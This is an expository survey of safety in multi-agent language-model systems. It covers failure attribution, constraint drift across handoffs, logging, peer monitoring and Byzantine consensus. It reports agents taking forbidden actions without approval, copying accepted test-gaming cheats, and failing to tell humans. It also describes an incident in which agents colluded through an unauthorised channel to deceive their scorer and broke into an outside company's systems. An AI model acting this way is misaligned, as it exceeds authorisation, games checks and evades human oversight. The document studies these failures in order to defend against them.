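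Choosing one decisive step also requires a rule about responsibility. Chen and colleagues choose the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If another agent was supposed to catch an error and missed it, they attribute the failure to that later step. Suppose a third agent in the shop had to test the combined program before release and didn't. Under this rule, that agent is responsible for the failure, though a developer might reasonably blame A's unannounced change. Even Chen and colleagues' expert annotators often disagreed before discussing their labels. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps.

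*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several plausible causes, and that benchmarks with one correct answer make language models look worse than they are. The broken invoice is an example, since A could have prevented it by sending a notice, or B by looking at the function again. A short list of possible causes may therefore be more useful than a single answer. In the CatchBench runs, RecordRoute's top three choices included the labelled step 78% of the time, compared with 35% for random choices.

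### Requirements that weaken in handoffs

In some runs, the agents gradually lose track of what the user asked for. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for when a safety requirement stops constraining the agents in practice during a run. To measure this drift, researchers have to compare what each agent received with the original request.

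*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for departures in 600 office tasks in which the user lets agents prepare something but reserves the final action. In one task, the agents may check payments to suppliers and draft a batch, but must not issue any payment without approval. The payment tool is available, and nobody tries to trick the agents. Software recorded whether the agents carried out a reserved action. A language-model judge looked for the handoff at which the user's restriction weakened or disappeared, and its judgments matched people's in 91% of a sample of cases.

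Agents working alone took reserved actions in 0.4% of tasks, averaged over five models, and agents working as peers did so in 0.7%. The rate was 11.7% for teams with supervisors, although they also finished more of the work. It was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. The models were the same throughout, which supports Cemri and colleagues' argument that a team's design can cause failures that its models would not produce alone.

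It is natural to expect a requirement to wear away a little at each handoff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this with a simple formula: if each handoff loses a share $\varepsilon$ of the user's intent, the share lost after $k$ handoffs is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

A hypothetical 3% loss at each handoff would add up to about 14% after five. In Xu and colleagues' three-level teams, however, the losses were unequal. The first handoff accounted for 72% of the recorded losses, compared with the roughly one-third expected if all three handoffs had lost 3%. A developer who can check only one message should therefore check the lead agent's first instructions.

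Lost requirements can't explain all the unauthorised actions, however. In three-level teams running on Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found that the requirement had weakened or disappeared in only 1.3%. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro were similar, at 23% and 1%. The judge may have missed many losses, but it is more likely that most of these agents acted against a requirement that had reached them.

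Teams running entirely on GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. The requirement weakened or disappeared in 45% of their runs, yet teams with supervisors took reserved actions in only 1% of tasks. When a Sol agent led workers on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate rose to 25%. The Sol workers apparently held back even when their instructions no longer told them to. Developers who count only forbidden actions would not notice the problem until they changed the workers.

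*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a requirement can lose its force while remaining in the text. In one example, a reviewer reports that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it. The next agent mentions the missing approval in its summary but calls it a formality that shouldn't delay the work. The agent that receives the summary acknowledges that the approval is missing but tries to send the document anyway.

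In each of 1,296 trials, a reviewer had correctly identified the requirement. The requirement never weakened when the software passed it on unchanged. After a simulated series of compressed handoffs, it had weakened in 97% of cases, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 32%. The researchers set up the handoffs to put pressure on the requirement and told the last agent not to let mere caveats stop it, so these rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work.

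Researchers also replayed 64 weakened handoffs twice each. Restoring the full requirement, including who could approve the action and what to do while waiting for approval, reduced forbidden actions from 85% to zero. Telling the last agent to check for authorisation reduced them to under 2%, but the handoffs were still wrong and could mislead any agent that used them later.

Checking tool calls against the original request avoids this dependence on handoffs. Xu and colleagues had a separate agent read the request and write a rule for each tool, and a monitor then compared every call with those rules. Unauthorised actions fell for every model, the share of tasks completed changed by at most 4.5 percentage points, and token use rose by 7% to 19%. When the agents passed the rules down the chain themselves, they made the rules so strict that the monitor blocked up to 55% of the calls the work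 required.

Ordinary code can do some of this checking. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, had an orchestrator copy each requirement word for word and add a test for it that software could run. On the same runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, the software caught 79% of the decisions that broke a requirement and a language-model checker caught 59%. When the researchers supplied a perfect list of requirements, the software missed no unsafe decisions. The misses therefore came from the orchestrator's list, which a developer could check against the request before work starts. The tasks had exact numerical answers, though, and many real requirements are harder to turn into a test.

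### How much of a run to record

A log of what agents wrote often doesn't contain enough information to explain a failure. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the original Who&When cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. On TraceElephant, removing the agents' inputs and the description of the system reduced accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30% to 17%. Accuracy in identifying the agent responsible fell less, from 66% to 54%. Rerunning parts of the job to test a suspected cause raised step accuracy to 33%, but this requires a working copy of the system as well as the log.

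The log should also include tool calls and their results, because acting against one's own reasoning was the second most common failure in MAST.

Recording every input in full can take up a great deal of space, since many systems send the model its earlier steps again each time. If each of $n$ steps adds $c$ tokens and the system resends everything so far, the recorded inputs come to

$$c+2c+\dots+nc=\frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

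tokens. With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens, a log of complete inputs would contain about 5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. A harness can avoid most of this by storing each message or file version once and recording which of them were in the agent's context at each step. Developers could then see whether B still had the old `get_price` in view when it wrote the invoice page, which a log of B's messages might not show.

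## Whether agents catch and report one another's misconduct

A log helps people work out what went wrong after a run, but teammates could act during it by objecting to a bad action, refusing to join in, or telling somebody who can stop it. In experiments, agents can be good at spotting misconduct when checking is their job, but they are much less dependable when they come across it during their own work. Seeing a teammate get away with misconduct can also lead them to do the same.

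### Norms, monitors and sanctions

Long before language models, researchers studied how software agents could police one another. In this research, a norm is a rule about what agents must, may or must not do. *A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems* describes observers that report agents' actions to monitors, which compare them with the norms to decide whether an agent has complied.

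*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) distinguishes two ways to uphold a norm. Regimentation makes violations impossible, as when Heng's harness blocked the 21st command run. Enforcement means responding to violations after they happen, for example with a penalty. Agents can then break a norm for a good reason, but someone has to notice the violation. Monitors often see only part of what happens, so the paper presents a way to reconstruct the actions they missed.

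Agents can monitor one another. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes agents that recognise a violation, choose a suitable sanction and apply it. But checking takes effort, so agents need a reason to do it. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes a system in which agents spend a token on each action and earn tokens by detecting violations. If agents break norms only by accident, the mechanism reaches an equilibrium in which they check every action and no violation goes undetected. If agents benefit from breaking a norm, the designer can make violations as rare as desired, but some remain.

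A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose it costs $c$ to check an action, finding a violation earns $r$, and agents break the norm with probability $p$. Checking pays only if

$$p\,r>c .$$

If violations became rarer than $c/r$, agents would stop checking, and breaking the norm would be safe again. The rate therefore settles near $c/r$. With a cost of 1 token and a reward of 100, about one action in 100 is a violation. A larger reward lowers the rate but gives agents more reason to make false accusations, or to stage a violation and split the reward.

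*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring* (2018) points out that the rewards can't come from fines if agents are free to leave and rejoin under another name. Its mechanism therefore funds them from fees for using the system. In simulations, the theoretical results held with as few as 1,000 agents, but most teams of language models are much smaller.

Penalties may also do little to deter an agent that stops existing when its task ends. Anthropic says that agents have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. Rewards within a run might work better, since a small bonus for sharing information nearly tripled o3's output in the game that Yadav and colleagues designed.

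Letting agents punish one another is also risky. In the experiment where three agents with incompatible orders sabotaged one another, Anthropic found that every model quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. Each agent was only following its own instructions, so any agent that punished the others was punishing teammates who had done nothing wrong when the conflict began.

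### Asking for an explanation first

An agent is less likely to make this mistake if it has to hear the other side. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want agents to be able to demand explanations from one another and to give them. They adopt a three-phase process from research on public administration. One agent explains what it did, and the other questions it and then reaches a judgment. The outcome may be a sanction, compensation, a correction of the harm, or a change that prevents a repetition.

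In their fictional example, robots are helping after an earthquake. One delivers supplies hours late, and the wounded get worse. The human operator asks why. The robot had taken a detour because another robot was rescuing casualties on the direct route, and it then met an obstacle that wasn't on its map. The operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. It replies that a norm allowed this only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old.

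No robot has broken a rule, so a penalty would achieve nothing. The operator changes the limit to one hour and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so that they can fly more often. A few days later several drones stop working for lack of maintenance, and the operator has to explain that decision to a supervisor.

Cranefield and Oren set out a research agenda but tested no system. For language models, the main difficulty is that an agent's explanation of its own actions may be untrue. In the online shop, B could ask A why it changed `get_price` without a notice, and A might give a sensible explanation that had nothing to do with the cause, so B would need to check the answer against the log. Cranefield and Oren expect agents to decide what to record in case somebody later asks, but it would be safer for the harness to decide, because an agent that had broken a rule could leave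 out the evidence.

### Detecting a liar

Some agents can notice misconduct when nobody has told them to look for it. In Anthropic's experiment with one lying scout among four, listeners running on Mythos 5 were still correct about 85% of the time when the scout lied often, compared with about 62% for the Sonnet models.

Anthropic also compared the listeners with two simple rules, one that averaged all the reports and one that stopped using a scout once two others had contradicted it. The newer models came closer to the results of perfect detection, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

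A listener can detect a scout's lie only if another scout reports on the same road. The scouts also followed a script, so they couldn't adapt when the listener stopped believing them. The experiment measured the listener's own decisions, which the lies made worse. It didn't test whether the listener would warn anyone else or object to misconduct that would benefit it.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

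Agents that build software together may well gain from a teammate's misconduct, because a trick that gets one program past a test can work for the next one too. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how software grades the work.

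Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain why if the task was impossible. A cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Software then marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't.

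When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, where each could open a file containing its teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison alone doesn't show that the accepted cheat was the cause, because the cheats arose within the teams, and those teams may have had problems that made cheating more likely. So Vaid also planted records and changed one feature at a time. The results below are all for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

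| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record, and a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, and a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
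| A cheat with no label, and a warning from an honest agent in the team chat | 21% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning in the team chat | 82% |

Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, which would explain why one sentence about acceptance led to so much cheating when there was no cheat to copy. The record may also show agents how to cheat. An agent whose correct code had failed could now see code that passed, which would explain why agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. Both probably contribute.

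The reviewer, another copy of gpt-5.6-luna, approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so the model could recognise the misconduct very well when its job was to judge it. Yet 59 of the 172 workers that saw the rejected cheats went on to cheat too, so better detection would hardly have helped in this case.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early and in the right place. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note that an honest agent had placed above its own code in the record had almost no effect. Once the software had accepted the cheat, most agents ignored even a warning in the chat. Vaid arranged all these warnings, so the experiments show how warnings affect agents but not how often agents give them unprompted.

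Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of the others that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The habit of cheating seems to stay mostly in an agent's context. When agents went on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Developers may be able to remove much of the effect by starting a new agent, as long as the record it reads contains no cheats.

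These conditions were unusually bad for honest agents, because the grading software rejected all correct work, whereas most software projects have tests that correct code can pass. Seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, even though no cheating was visible. About four fifths of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid counts an agent once for each round it worked.

Other models varied widely. A single accepted cheat raised the share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%, and of gpt-5.6-terra agents from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These results don't establish a ranking of the companies, however. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

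### Example and permission

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The study used seven software repairs, each with a real fault to fix and a test that no correct repair could pass. The agents were not allowed to edit the test. In some episodes, they read that another agent had edited it without penalty, and in others that the edit had been blocked and reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never edited the test in the 104 usable episodes under these two conditions.

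The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because Vaid found that every OpenAI model tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Zhang's agents read one sentence about a peer, while Vaid's could open working code that the grading software had accepted. In two of Zhang's three set-ups, the instructions also stated that a peer's behaviour is not permission.

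In 52 further episodes, Zhang's agents received a forged message saying a human had cleared them to edit the test, and three agents edited it. Two of the three were among seven Sol agents that could edit files freely, and five of those seven had treated the edit as a real option. The numbers are small, but together the two studies suggest that agents pay more attention to signs that the system approves of a violation than to the fact that a colleague committed one.

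### Dissent in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents faced the same kind of choice outside a controlled study. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and many of the agents had tasks they apparently could not solve. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and began working together to deceive the software they thought would score them. Along the way, hundreds of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

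Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. During the busiest period, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined. Many had noted that the attack was outside their assignment. One summed up its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

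The agents' main motive was probably not to follow their peers' example. The investigators used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators had no comparison group of agents that discovered the same opportunity alone, so we don't know how many would have gone ahead if others had not already done so.

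A few agents did object. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also mentions agents that withdrew, and some that acted to stop the transfer of private data. In another case, an agent that wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access first asked the group whether anyone objected. A second agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied.

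Peers could also persuade an agent to set aside its doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that had concluded it should not run unauthorised code on an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no authority to approve this, so its message resembled the forged permission in Zhang's study.

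No agent told a human about the attack, and when Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts, they found only three to six agents that had even considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, to the group that was carrying out the attack. The investigators relied on automated searches and spent only six days at OpenAI, so they may have missed cases. They also studied only agents that had used the board, which leaves out any that never joined the group.

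These reasons don't show that the agents were shielding one another. To test whether models shield one another, researchers would have to give agents a working way to report misconduct and vary whether the wrongdoer is a teammate, a copy of the same model, or a stranger.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication arose from training its models to work in teams. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that such training may also make agents more likely to comply with other agents' requests or copy their behaviour. If so, it would also make them worse at catching and reporting one another's misconduct, though neither organisation has tested this directly.

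### Copies of one model share their mistakes

A second opinion is worth less if it comes from an agent that thinks the same way. Copies with similar contexts tend to act alike, like the 18 agents that all chose the name "mvp-game-loop". In another Anthropic experiment, agents wrote short stories with no guidance on the subject, and several in different runs called their first one "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another, agents had to build something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects failed in similar ways, although they could have warned one another.

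A small calculation shows what this does to a team of checkers. Suppose each checker misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent, $n$ checkers all miss the same error with probability $0.2^n$, which is 0.8% for three checkers. Now suppose that half of the misses come from a blind spot that all copies of the model share. A share $s=0.1$ of errors is then invisible to every copy. Each copy misses any other error with probability $r=1/9$, and the chance that all of them miss an error is

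$$s+(1-s)\,r^{\,n}.$$

One copy misses 20%, three copies miss about 10.1%, and a hundred copies would still miss 10%, because adding copies removes careless mistakes but not the blind spot they share.

These percentages are invented, and there is little direct evidence on how much real checkers overlap. In the closest measurement, Zhang put three agents with a shared message board on each impossible repair. Teams of three Sol agents diagnosed the contradiction in 14 of 21 episodes, and teams with one Sol, one Fable and one Gemini agent did so in 19 of 21. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Zhang ran no teams of three Fable or three Gemini agents, so the mixed teams may have done better because they included a stronger model.

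The teams differed more clearly in how often they then escalated to a human. The mixed teams did so 23 times in those 21 episodes and the Sol teams 10 times, but all 10 of the Sol teams' reports concerned a faulty editing tool in a single episode. In the mixed teams, Sol often found the problem first, Fable reminded the others of the rule and escalated, and Gemini checked the claim against the rules. A team of copies may therefore lack a member inclined to report problems, as well as a fresh view of the facts, because the copies share the same inclinations.

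Misconduct, like error, can be correlated across agents. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that when something in a run leads one agent to misbehave, it may lead other instances to do the same. If all three did, a developer who relied on three copies to monitor one another would have no working monitor left.

A copy can still be a useful checker, however. Vaid's reviewer used the same model as the workers and caught almost every cheat. Its separate context and different job may matter as much as the model when the misconduct is easy to see. An outside model should help most with errors that the model that made them is likely to miss, as when GPT-4o caught only 21% of the runs in which GPT-4o-mini had invented facts. Even then, models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so changing the supplier won't remove all the errors they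 both miss.

### Making peer checks count

A checker from another company can still fail if it accepts its teammates' claims without checking them. In Zhang's teams, when an agent posted a diagnosis on the board, its teammates usually opened the relevant code or test before endorsing the diagnosis or changing course. Developers can encourage such checks by having agents attach evidence to their claims, such as the line of code or the test result.

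Claims of authority need different treatment, because an agent often can't verify them by looking at the work. During the Hugging Face incident, agents worried about impersonation and began signing important messages cryptographically. At least one then acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature would only have shown who sent the message, not whether the sender had the right to authorise an attack. A harness that kept the list of permissions and refused any action not on it, regardless of what agents claimed in their messages, would be more reliable.

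Developers also need to be careful about what the common record presents as approved. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. Reversal offers limited protection, since 68% of agents copied a cheat even after an audit had reversed its acceptance. Removing rejected cheats from the record might work better, because later agents couldn't copy them, but Vaid leaves this for future research. Developers would need to keep a copy elsewhere for investigators.

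Whether agents report a problem depends heavily on their instructions. In all of Zhang's set-ups, agents could choose from seven actions, including escalating to a human. Fable, working alone, escalated in all 53 episodes when its instructions left open what to do about a contradictory test, but in 6 of 28 when they told it to stop if it found a flawed test. It followed the rule equally well in both cases, but under the second set of instructions people would usually not have learned about the problem from a report. A developer who wants reports should therefore ask for them explicitly.

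Somebody also has to act on the reports. In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. When a security incident began in early July, the leaders handling it did not yet understand how important the agents' communication was. They rebuilt the affected service, the evaluations resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. If an agent had sent a warning in June, it might have been handled the same way.

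OpenAI has since connected its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. This monitoring is separate from the team of agents, so it doesn't depend on any of them reporting misconduct.

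A similar rule could apply to reports from agents, but people can investigate only so many. The ten reports about one broken tool in Zhang's study show how quickly trivial reports can fill a channel. The harness could group reports about the same event and attach the relevant part of the log, so that the recipient can check the evidence without deciding which agent to believe. It could also hold the disputed work until the recipient answers, since in Vaid's experiments a warning did far more good before the software had accepted the cheat than afterwards.

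## Reaching agreement and knowing that it has been reached

Agents that check one another's work still have to make decisions together. In the online shop, A and B might have to decide whether `get_price` should take a currency or whether a separate function should convert prices. Either design would work if both agents used it. Computer scientists began studying such problems decades ago for machines that follow fixed programs, and recent experiments have tested how well groups of language models solve them.

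### Agreement, validity and termination

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give the three classical requirements for consensus:

- Agreement. No two properly working agents decide on different values.
- Validity. If a properly working agent decides on a value, a properly working agent proposed it.
- Termination. Every properly working agent eventually decides.

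A group can easily meet any two of agreement, validity and termination. Agents that always choose the same fixed value, whatever anyone proposed, meet agreement and termination. Agents that each stick to their own proposal meet validity and termination. Agents that never decide anything meet agreement and validity. Meeting all three is much harder when some members are Byzantine and may tell different partners different things.

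### Why three agents can't tolerate one traitor

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that a group of three computers cannot tolerate a faulty one, contrary to what engineers had generally assumed.

Suppose an orchestrator orders A and B either to keep the old `get_price` or to change it, and A and B then tell each other which order they received. One of the three may be Byzantine. If the orchestrator is honest, every honest agent must follow its order. If the orchestrator is Byzantine, A and B must still do the same thing as each other. Consider two cases:

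- The orchestrator is honest and orders both agents to change the function. B is Byzantine and tells A that its order was to keep it. A must follow the honest orchestrator and change the function.
- The orchestrator is Byzantine. It orders A to change the function and B to keep it, and B truthfully tells A about its order.

A receives the same messages in both cases, so it changes the function in the second case too. But B can't rule out that the orchestrator is honest and A is lying, so B has to keep the function. The two honest agents have made incompatible decisions. More messages don't help, because the Byzantine member can keep sending whatever makes the two cases look alike.

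Consensus among three agents is therefore also impossible. If they could reach it, each could propose the order it had received, and the result would solve the orchestrator's problem.

A fourth agent, C, makes the problem solvable. The orchestrator sends its order to A, B and C, each passes on what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three reports it has. If the orchestrator is honest and B lies, A still has two correct reports, from the orchestrator and C. If the orchestrator lies, the other three pass on their orders truthfully, so they all have the same three reports and follow the same majority.

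In general, $N$ agents can tolerate $F$ Byzantine members if and only if

$$N\ge 3F+1 .$$

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease express this limit as a requirement that more than two thirds of the generals be loyal. The limit also applies to larger groups. If six agents could tolerate two traitors, then three agents could each simulate two of the six and tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

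The method with four agents takes two rounds of messages, one for the orders and one for passing them on. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites the general result that exact agreement needs at least $F+1$ rounds. Roughly, this is because a different Byzantine agent could mislead the others in each of the first $F$ rounds.

Digital signatures reduce the number of agents required to $2F+1$. B can't invent an order from an honest orchestrator because it can't forge the signature. If B shows A a signed order that contradicts A's, both know that the orchestrator lied and can fall back on a choice they agreed in advance. A harness that shows every message to the whole team also prevents any agent from telling A one thing and B another. All these results assume that messages arrive on time, unlike in the case of the two generals, whose messenger is unreliable.

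### Groups that never settle

The bound shows only that some algorithm will succeed, and a group of language models may not follow such an algorithm. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* with a game in which agents have to settle on a number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent starts with a random number, and no agent has a reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposes a number and gives a reason, sees everyone's proposals, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it.

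Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without Byzantine agents succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of 16.

A simple program could easily solve this version of the game. Every agent sees the same proposals, so they could all adopt the lowest number from the first round and stop.

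Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Adding just one made the success rate fall sharply. The voting rule can't fully explain this, because six of the eight honest agents could still end the game by themselves. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result, so the Byzantine agents did their damage mainly by preventing a decision. They did this even though the game did not let them send different messages to different agents.

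Even with no Byzantine agents present, Qwen3-14B groups succeeded in 59.1% of runs when the instructions said there might be some, compared with 75.4% when the instructions didn't mention them. Warning agents about bad partners may therefore make them less likely to succeed, at least with small models like these.

### Dropping extreme proposals

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, all using the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and a growing number of Byzantine ones. Their agents didn't vote. The game ran for a fixed number of rounds, and the group succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number at the end. The classical bound allows up to seven Byzantine agents in this game, since $15+7\ge 3\cdot 7+1$.

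The groups often failed well inside that range. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agents weren't following a suitable algorithm. With six Byzantine agents, groups failed in every trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Some groups also failed with no Byzantine agents. Nobody had to vote, so the agents' difficulty can't have been only in recognising that they already agreed.

The researchers then added a filter from classical algorithms. Before an agent sees the proposals, software sorts them and removes the $F$ lowest and the $F$ highest. If there are two Byzantine agents ($F = 2$) and the proposals are 1, 20, 22, 23, 25, 26 and 49, the filter removes 1, 20, 26 and 49, and the agent sees 22, 23 and 25. A Byzantine proposal can survive only if it lies between honest ones, because at most $F$ proposals can be above all the honest ones and at most $F$ below them. The classical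 algorithms then use a fixed formula to compute the next proposal from the remaining numbers, but here the language model still chose it.

With the filter, the groups succeeded almost every time. This didn't require knowing the exact number of Byzantine agents. In one test, software always removed six numbers from each end, and the groups succeeded in all ten trials whether they had zero, two or four Byzantine agents. Without the filter, groups succeeded in six, three and two of ten trials, respectively. The filter may help even without Byzantine agents because it leaves each agent only two or three middle numbers to consider.

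It also kept working with more than seven Byzantine agents, although the theorem does not guarantee this. Anand and Pappas explain that their Byzantine agents pushed towards 0 or 50, and the filter removes such proposals. A cleverer opponent could propose numbers inside the honest agents' range.

Another test used a network in which each agent heard from only some of the others, and its software trimmed the proposals it received from them. The network met the classical condition for tolerating up to four Byzantine agents. Groups with four or fewer already did well without trimming, so trimming added little.

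Most decisions in a software team aren't numbers, so discarding the highest and lowest values can't settle the design of an invoice page. A harness could still take over the step these agents found hard. Once A and B have each proposed a design, the harness could apply a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the first proposal that passes the tests, and record the result as final. The agents would then need judgement to produce good options, but not to work out whether they had agreed.

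### Agreement that lasts more than one round

Agents that reason about a problem can change their answers, so a majority in one round may not last into the next. Ruan and colleagues give the example of three agents working on a number sequence, who first answer 17, 17 and 13. After the agents read one another's reasoning, one of them corrects its mistake, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer, 17.

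Their protocol, Aegean, waits for a majority that lasts.

1. A leader sends the task to all the agents, and each writes a solution.
2. Once enough agents have replied, the leader sends their solutions and reasoning to everyone.
3. Each agent reads these and writes a revised solution.
4. The leader counts the answers. If the same answer has had enough supporters for enough rounds in a row, the leader returns it, and the software cancels any work still in progress. Otherwise the agents go through another round.

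Let $n_t(s)$ be the number of agents that give answer $s$ in round $t$. Aegean returns $s$ in round $t$ if

$$n_{t-j}(s)\ge\alpha\quad\text{for } j=0,1,\dots,\beta-1 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of supporters required and $\beta$ is the number of consecutive rounds. The usual setting for three agents is $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=2$. In the example, 17 has two supporters for only one round. The count starts again when 13 takes the lead, and Aegean returns 13 if it still has two supporters in the third round.

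On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85% with $\beta=1$ to about 98% with $\beta=2$. Waiting longer did not improve accuracy further. In a test with five agents on olympiad problems, requiring four or five supporters was no more accurate than requiring three.

The researchers compared Aegean with a system in which every agent finishes every round and the group then votes.

| Problems | Best single model | Full rounds, then a vote | Aegean | Tokens per problem, vote | Tokens per problem, Aegean |
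|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93% | 98% | 97% | 5,700 | 1,300 |
| School competition (AIME) | 46.7% | 60% | 60% | 59,900 | 46,000 |
| Olympiad (IMO) | 18% | 49.5% | 47% | 73,800 | 64,800 |

Aegean was also faster, mainly because it didn't wait for the slowest agent. With commercial models, it took 8 seconds instead of 49 on the school problems and 199 instead of 544 on the olympiad ones.

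Ruan and colleagues prove that the Aegean protocol's successive answers never get worse, but the proof assumes that an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own test contradicts this. They showed Llama-3.1-8B the solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which had solved 70% of the competition problems. Llama improved from 3% to 54.4%, so on at least 15% of the problems it was shown a correct solution and still gave a wrong answer. The protocol allows for agents that crash, but not for Byzantine agents, which can behave arbitrarily.

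### Agreeing on the wrong answer

A group can meet all three classical requirements and still agree on a wrong answer, as long as a properly working agent proposed it. Once every agent has copied that answer, the agreement is stable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this false consensus and describes two ways it can arise. Agents may make the same mistake independently because their models are alike, or they may conform to one another.

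Using different models only partly solves the first problem. The report cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would give the same one only a third of the time.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested conformity in a debate about a faulty smartphone. Analyst agents read customers' complaints about heat and battery life and favoured slowing down the processor. Engineer agents had diagnostic logs showing that a software defect was the cause, and they favoured a patch, which was the right answer. A moderator heard both sides for five rounds and then decided.

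With seven analysts and three engineers, the moderator first favoured the patch but then chose the wrong remedy in all four runs. With three analysts and seven engineers, it first favoured the wrong remedy but switched to the patch in three of four runs. It apparently followed the larger group whether or not that group had the better evidence. Although there were very few runs, the result is a problem for any system that treats the moderator as an independent check on the majority.

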